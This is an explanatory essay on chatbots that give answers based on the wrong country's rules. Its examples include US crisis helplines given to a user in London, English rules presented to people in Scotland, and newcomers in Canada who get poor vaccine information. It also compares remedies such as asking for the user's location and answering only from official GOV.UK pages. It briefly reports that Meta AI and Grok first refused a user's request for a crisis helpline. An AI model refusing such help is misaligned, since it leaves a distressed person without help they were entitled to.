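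Users may be harmed most when they wrongly believe they lack a right. Someone who applies to the wrong agency loses a few weeks, but the agency may point out the error. But a worker in Lyon who reads that employers can dismiss people without explanation, as most American employers can, has no reason to contact a lawyer or a union, so nobody gets a chance to correct the mistake. Such cases also leave almost no record, and the published ones come mostly from testers and from users who noticed that something was wrong.

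The expected cost of an answer is roughly:

cost = P(wrong rules) × P(user does not notice) × P(user acts on them) × average loss

Nearly all the audits of language models measure only the first factor, and nobody has used them to count missed deadlines or unclaimed benefits.

Even a user who finds the mistake in time has done extra work. Researchers call the effort of dealing with government administrative burden, and usually divide it into learning the rules, complying with them and coping with the stress. An answer about the wrong country can add to all three, because the user may study a programme that doesn't exist locally, gather documents for it and conclude that the system is hopeless.

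The user also usually bears the loss. Which?, a British consumer organisation, warns that people who act on a wrong answer from the government's own chatbot must still pay the tax they owe, and may be fined for missing a deadline. HMRC, the British tax authority, may have to honour its own bad advice, but only if it was reasonable to rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it was an abuse of power. Someone who relied on ChatGPT could not make that argument, because the advice did not come from HMRC. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes four imagined cases, including an assistant that gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims, and finds significant gaps in the law in all four.

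### Crisis lines for the wrong country

The clearest documented cases concern suicide and crisis helplines, where the right answer depends almost entirely on location. In December 2025, Hart tested chatbots for the American technology site The Verge (*Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*). Hart, who lives in London, told each chatbot about thoughts of self-harm and asked for a helpline number.

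| Product | First response to a user in London |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | British helplines |
| Claude, Character.AI, DeepSeek | American helplines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a request for the user's location |
| Earkick, Therachat, Ash (mental health apps) | American helplines only |
| Meta AI | A refusal, then helplines in Florida after Hart reworded the request |
| Grok | A refusal, with a link to an international association |
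| Replika | No acknowledgement of the request, then British helplines when Hart repeated it |

This was one reporter's test with one main prompt, and some of the products have changed since. Meta said it had fixed a technical fault, and its chatbot gave local helplines when Hart tried again. But the results show two different causes. Earkick's co-founder said that its web app would show American contacts when it had no location, so that default was a design choice. Claude had the location but didn't apply it: it gave American numbers, even though it could correctly tell Hart where he was when he asked.

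Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* summarises a larger study in which the university's researchers sent increasingly alarming messages to 29 apps offering mental health support. Most of the apps gave American emergency numbers. After the researchers supplied a location, just over half gave the right number.

Psychologists told Hart that such mistakes could be dangerous. Ashleigh Golden, who teaches at Stanford and works for a health technology company, said that people in acute distress may not have the energy to solve the problem and may take an unhelpful reply as confirmation that nothing will help. These expert judgements are reasonable, but neither test followed real users, so neither shows how often such harm occurs.

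### Law, tax and voting

In an early test, the Open University asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard six questions of the kind its free law clinic receives. The first answers often relied on American law, and often did not make this obvious. The versions tested are long out of date.

In more recent British tests, AI tools made a different mistake, applying the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to another. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools in September 2025. The tools commonly missed that rules differ within the UK, particularly on legal questions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a test by Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, which put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Several models presented one nation's rules as if they applied in all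 four.

Neither organisation says what share of answers had this fault, but one example shows how it can cost a user money. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, found that the model Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. It isn't available there, because Scotland has its own payment from a different agency, and parents have a limited time to claim it. A woman who followed this answer would apply to the wrong agency and could miss the Scottish payment if she discovered the mistake too late.

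According to Local Government Lawyer, the think tank Demos tested five AI products on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election and found wrong information about whether voters needed to bring identification. Voters must show photo ID in UK general elections but not in Scottish Parliament elections, so the most likely error is that a chatbot applied the UK rule to the Scottish election. That mistake could also lead someone without a passport or driving licence not to vote.

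These tests do not prove that American answers are disappearing, because they used different questions and products from the early tests, and many of the questions contained British terms. It would make sense, though, for products that can detect a user's country to make fewer mistakes about the country but still make them about the region.

### Who is least likely to notice?

When a language model applies the wrong system's rules, the error is harder to see the more that system resembles the user's own. An answer that gives the English rules on prescriptions or student fees looks normal to a resident of Glasgow because it mentions pounds, the NHS and the right prime minister. A Honduran who gets Mexican rules in good Spanish has the same problem. People in small countries may also find less written about their own law to check an answer against.

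Newcomers to a country may not notice when an answer relies on another country's rules, even if the error would be obvious to other residents. Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar (2024), in *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers*, argue that immigrants and refugees in Canada have difficulty checking answers because they do not know the country's institutions and may struggle with the language. Staff at settlement organisations told the researchers that newcomers mostly used ChatGPT to fill in forms, where a mistake goes straight into an application.

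The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, in 32 languages, which vaccines a newcomer's children should get in Canada, and counted how many of the 11 vaccines in the Canadian standard each answer mentioned. The English answer covered 91 per cent, the Chinese 64, the Arabic 45 and the Hindi 27. Answers in Tamil, Somali, Igbo and Gujarati mentioned none, even when the researchers asked three times. The model is old, and current ones would almost certainly do much better. The test also measured what was missing from the answers, not whether the model gave another country's schedule. Still, the people who get the worst answers tend to be those who have the most trouble checking them. A parent who writes in Tamil because her English is weak would have been told none of the vaccines and would have struggled to check the answer against an official page in English.

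Nejadgholi and colleagues add that a model that is usually right could be more dangerous than one that is often wrong, because people stop checking. This is possible, but trust would have to grow a lot. If a new model makes half as many mistakes, users would have to be twice as likely to act on each one for the harm to stay the same. That cannot happen if users already acted on more than half of the mistakes.

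People who notice the error are often those who needed the answer least. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, includes a report of a user who noticed that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong tax credits and insurance rates. The user worried about less informed people with the same question.

### How many people could this affect?

A rare mistake can still affect many people. In a survey of 4,189 British adults for Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, 51 per cent said they used AI to search the web, equivalent to more than 25 million people. Nearly half of these users trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent. Twelve per cent said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice. If each of the 25 million asked one question a year that depended on the jurisdiction, and one in 1,000 acted on a rule from the wrong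 place, that would be 25,000 people a year in one country. The one in 1,000 is invented, and no study yet provides a real figure.

The rate is probably lower than audits suggest, because people often name their country or mention something local, and the audits mostly used direct connections to models, with no information about the user. Hart found that the chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all identify his location when asked. Which? ran its tests from a British internet address, and none of the five faulty answers that Laughlin describes in detail used American rules, although one question asked only what rights people have if a builder does a bad job. This is weak evidence, because a magazine picked out those five answers for other faults, but it suggests that someone using an ordinary chatbot app in a large country gets American law less often than a developer who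 sends the same words directly to the model.

### Asking for the country

The most direct remedy is for the chatbot to ask the user a clarifying question. The British government added this feature to GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about public services, after a trial in which some people got no answer because their questions were ambiguous. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot now answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope, but gives no earlier figure, so it is unclear how much the clarifying questions helped.

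Clarifying questions also take time. GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and people in the trials were more satisfied when answers came faster. If a clarifying question takes as long to appear as an answer, it doubles the wait, and the user still has to read it and reply. A chatbot that asks once and remembers the country avoids this delay in later conversations, which makes asking worthwhile even when most users live in the country it would have guessed.

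The experts Hart interviewed would have preferred the chatbots to ask for a location before giving a crisis helpline number, not after giving the wrong one. But someone in crisis may give up if they have to answer a question first. If a product already has a likely location, it should show the local helplines at once and let the user change the country. OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* describes nearly this arrangement. A partner organisation, ThroughLine, supplies helplines based on the user's location, so the number does not depend on what the model learned in training.

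Which? advises users to say whether they want the rules for Scotland or for England and Wales. This requires no work from developers and probably works well for people who follow it, but it doesn't help the users most at risk, who don't know that the rules differ.

### Saying which country an answer covers

Reading a scope statement takes users less time than answering a question, but they may skip it. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), an assessment by LITRG, a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, gives an example. The testers asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back a winter heating payment. The answer began with a confident no, and the advice to check whether the person's income from all sources was over the £35,000 limit came further down. LITRG fears that many people would stop reading after the first line.

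A scope statement should therefore come in the first sentence and name the place. In "In England, you pay a charge for each prescription", naming the place adds only two words. "Rules may vary by location" at the end of an answer is much weaker, because it gives readers in Cardiff no reason to think the charge doesn't apply to them. The Government Digital Service found that users expected warnings about accuracy and liked having links to check, but the trials did not test whether naming the country an answer covers changes what people do. An experiment could easily test this by giving people in Scotland the answer about England with and without the words "In England" and asking what they would do next.

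### Passing on the user's location

A product can also tell the model where the user is. Hart's results suggest that this works well for general chatbots, which gave suitable helplines once he said he was in the UK. Veselovsky and colleagues found that models did much better on local questions when the prompt stated the country. The Polish study suggests that this may not work for small specialist apps.

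The extra sentence in the system prompt takes almost no effort to add, but the developer has to get the location from somewhere. In the forum thread *Models are told the user is in the USA*, someone advised developers to use either an approximate region derived from the internet address or a place that the user selects. A place the user selects is better when available, because an internet address shows where a connection appears to come from, which may not be where the user is. When Hart used a VPN, software that makes a connection seem to come from another country, ChatGPT and Gemini gave helplines for that country. This helps testers check answers for other countries, but it also means that someone in London using an American VPN may be given American helplines.

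Even a correct location can point to the wrong law.

| Question | Which place usually matters | Who gets a wrong answer based on location |
|---|---|---|
| Which crisis line can I call? | Where the person in danger is now | Someone asking for a friend abroad |
| Do I have to file a tax return? | Where the person is resident for tax, and sometimes their citizenship | An American living in Berlin, who normally has to file in both countries |
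| Does my employer have to pay me when I'm ill? | Where the person works | Someone who lives in France and works in Geneva |
| Can I vote in the national election? | The person's citizenship | A Canadian living in Paris |

A developer can allow for these cases by telling the model to treat the location as a clue. The system prompt might say, "The user's account is set to Scotland. If the user mentions another place, use that place. If the answer depends on citizenship or workplace, ask." This would also help the Chinese student in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese. Testers would need to check that models given this instruction don't overuse the location, for example by describing Scottish judges when someone in Edinburgh asks about the US Supreme Court.

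Users also lose some privacy when they share their location. Most questions require only the country, which identifies hardly anyone. Questions about devolved benefits or local schools require a region or council, which reveals more and is harder to determine reliably from an internet address. People with an uncertain immigration status may have good reason not to share where they live. One of the doctors behind the Polish study wants chatbots to give local emergency numbers and protect users' data. A setting that stores only a country or region would do both reasonably well.

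GOV.UK Chat takes the most cautious approach. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, the model receives the question and passages from the government's website. The record doesn't mention the user's location, so a user in Wales has to mention Wales in the question. The system also rejects any question that contains an email address, phone number or card number, and it stores questions for 12 months.

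### Answering from official pages

A chatbot that can read only one government's website is unlikely to recommend another government's programmes. Open web search gives no such protection, as Ceron and colleagues found, so the sources have to be restricted. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and the official record describe how this works:

1. The developers remove pages that are out of date or likely to contain personal data, and split the rest into about 700,000 short passages.
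2. When a question arrives, a model from Anthropic's Claude series decides whether to answer it, ask for more detail or decline.
3. A search compares the meaning of the question with the passages, and gives extra weight to current and authoritative pages.
4. Claude writes an answer from the best passages, with links to them.
5. A second check reviews the answer before the user sees it.

The system prompt also tells Claude to ignore what it learned in training. Claude could still use some outside knowledge despite this instruction, but it is unlikely to mention the IRS when it has been given British passages.

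The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in its earliest test to 90 per cent, partly because the underlying models improved. The standard is strict, and many answers that failed it were incomplete. If the 90 per cent applies only to questions the chatbot answered, about 79 per cent of questions within its scope (0.88 × 0.90) got an accurate answer. The developers also say the chatbot outperforms widely used chatbots on questions about government, but they published no figures for those chatbots.

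Independent testing by LITRG in May 2026 found accuracy below 90 per cent on common tax questions, though the sample was small. The chatbot said that someone who gives a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. British law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. Using official sources largely prevents errors that come from applying another country's rules, but not other errors such as this one.

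They can also introduce their own default. GOV.UK covers many subjects, such as schools and social care, mainly for England, because the governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland publish their own guidance on other sites. A parent in Glasgow who asks GOV.UK Chat about school places could get no answer, or an answer that applies to England, with an official link that makes it more convincing. The developers could check this by reporting accuracy separately for users in each nation, but so far they have published a single figure for all topics.

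The quality of the source material also limits a chatbot's answers. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) warns departments that the chatbot can only be as good as what they publish. Britain has a large website maintained by professional editors. A small country with scattered or outdated guidance would have to improve it first, which is expensive but would also help people who never use a chatbot.

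The final difficulty is that the chatbot reaches few people. The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users when the government added the chatbot to it in May 2026, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. That is about 2 per cent of the number of Britons who search with AI, and not all registered users will have turned the chatbot on. Most people will keep asking ChatGPT or Gemini, so those products would have to retrieve official pages themselves.

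### Local versions and national models

OpenAI has published the most explicit policy on adapting a chatbot to a country. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a trial version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Under this policy, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must say what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets rules for how its models should behave, contains a similar commitment to disclose significant changes.

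These rules address the danger that a government could use a local version to hide facts from its citizens. They are less useful for the ordinary problem of which country's tax deadline to give. The policy allows ChatGPT to give an Estonian the Estonian deadline, since that doesn't change any facts, but the 2026 announcement does not specify which country ChatGPT should assume when a question names none. The announcement also reports no results from Estonia.

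Little evidence suggests that further training would stop models from defaulting to one country's institutions. Mukherjee and colleagues improved small models only slightly by labelling news articles with their location. Veselovsky and colleagues could shift a model towards a country by altering its internal numbers, but only in multiple-choice tests. A company that tunes a model for one country also has to repeat the work for each new country and each new model. Adding a location and an official page to the prompt works with any model.

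Some governments and universities have built their own models, such as Apertus, which Switzerland's public universities released in 2025. There can be good reasons to do this, including control over data and better support for local languages, but such models have a mixed record of reducing American defaults. In Wang and Suresh's audit, Chinese-developed models answering in English used American rules nearly as often as American models did. In a comparison by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, the French company Mistral's model mentioned the United States far more often after tuning than before.

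Even a national model that assumed its own country would only replace one default with another. A question in German may come from Zurich, Vienna or Berlin, so a Swiss default would mislead most of those users. That default would suit a service that only Swiss residents use, but the operator of such a service already knows the country and could specify it for any model.

The British developers faced this choice. One of them told a reader that the team had tested several models, including open-source ones, and chose based on accuracy within an acceptable waiting time. They ended up supplying an American model with British government pages. For a country that cannot afford to train a leading model, this is probably the better use of money, as long as the contract lets it switch suppliers.
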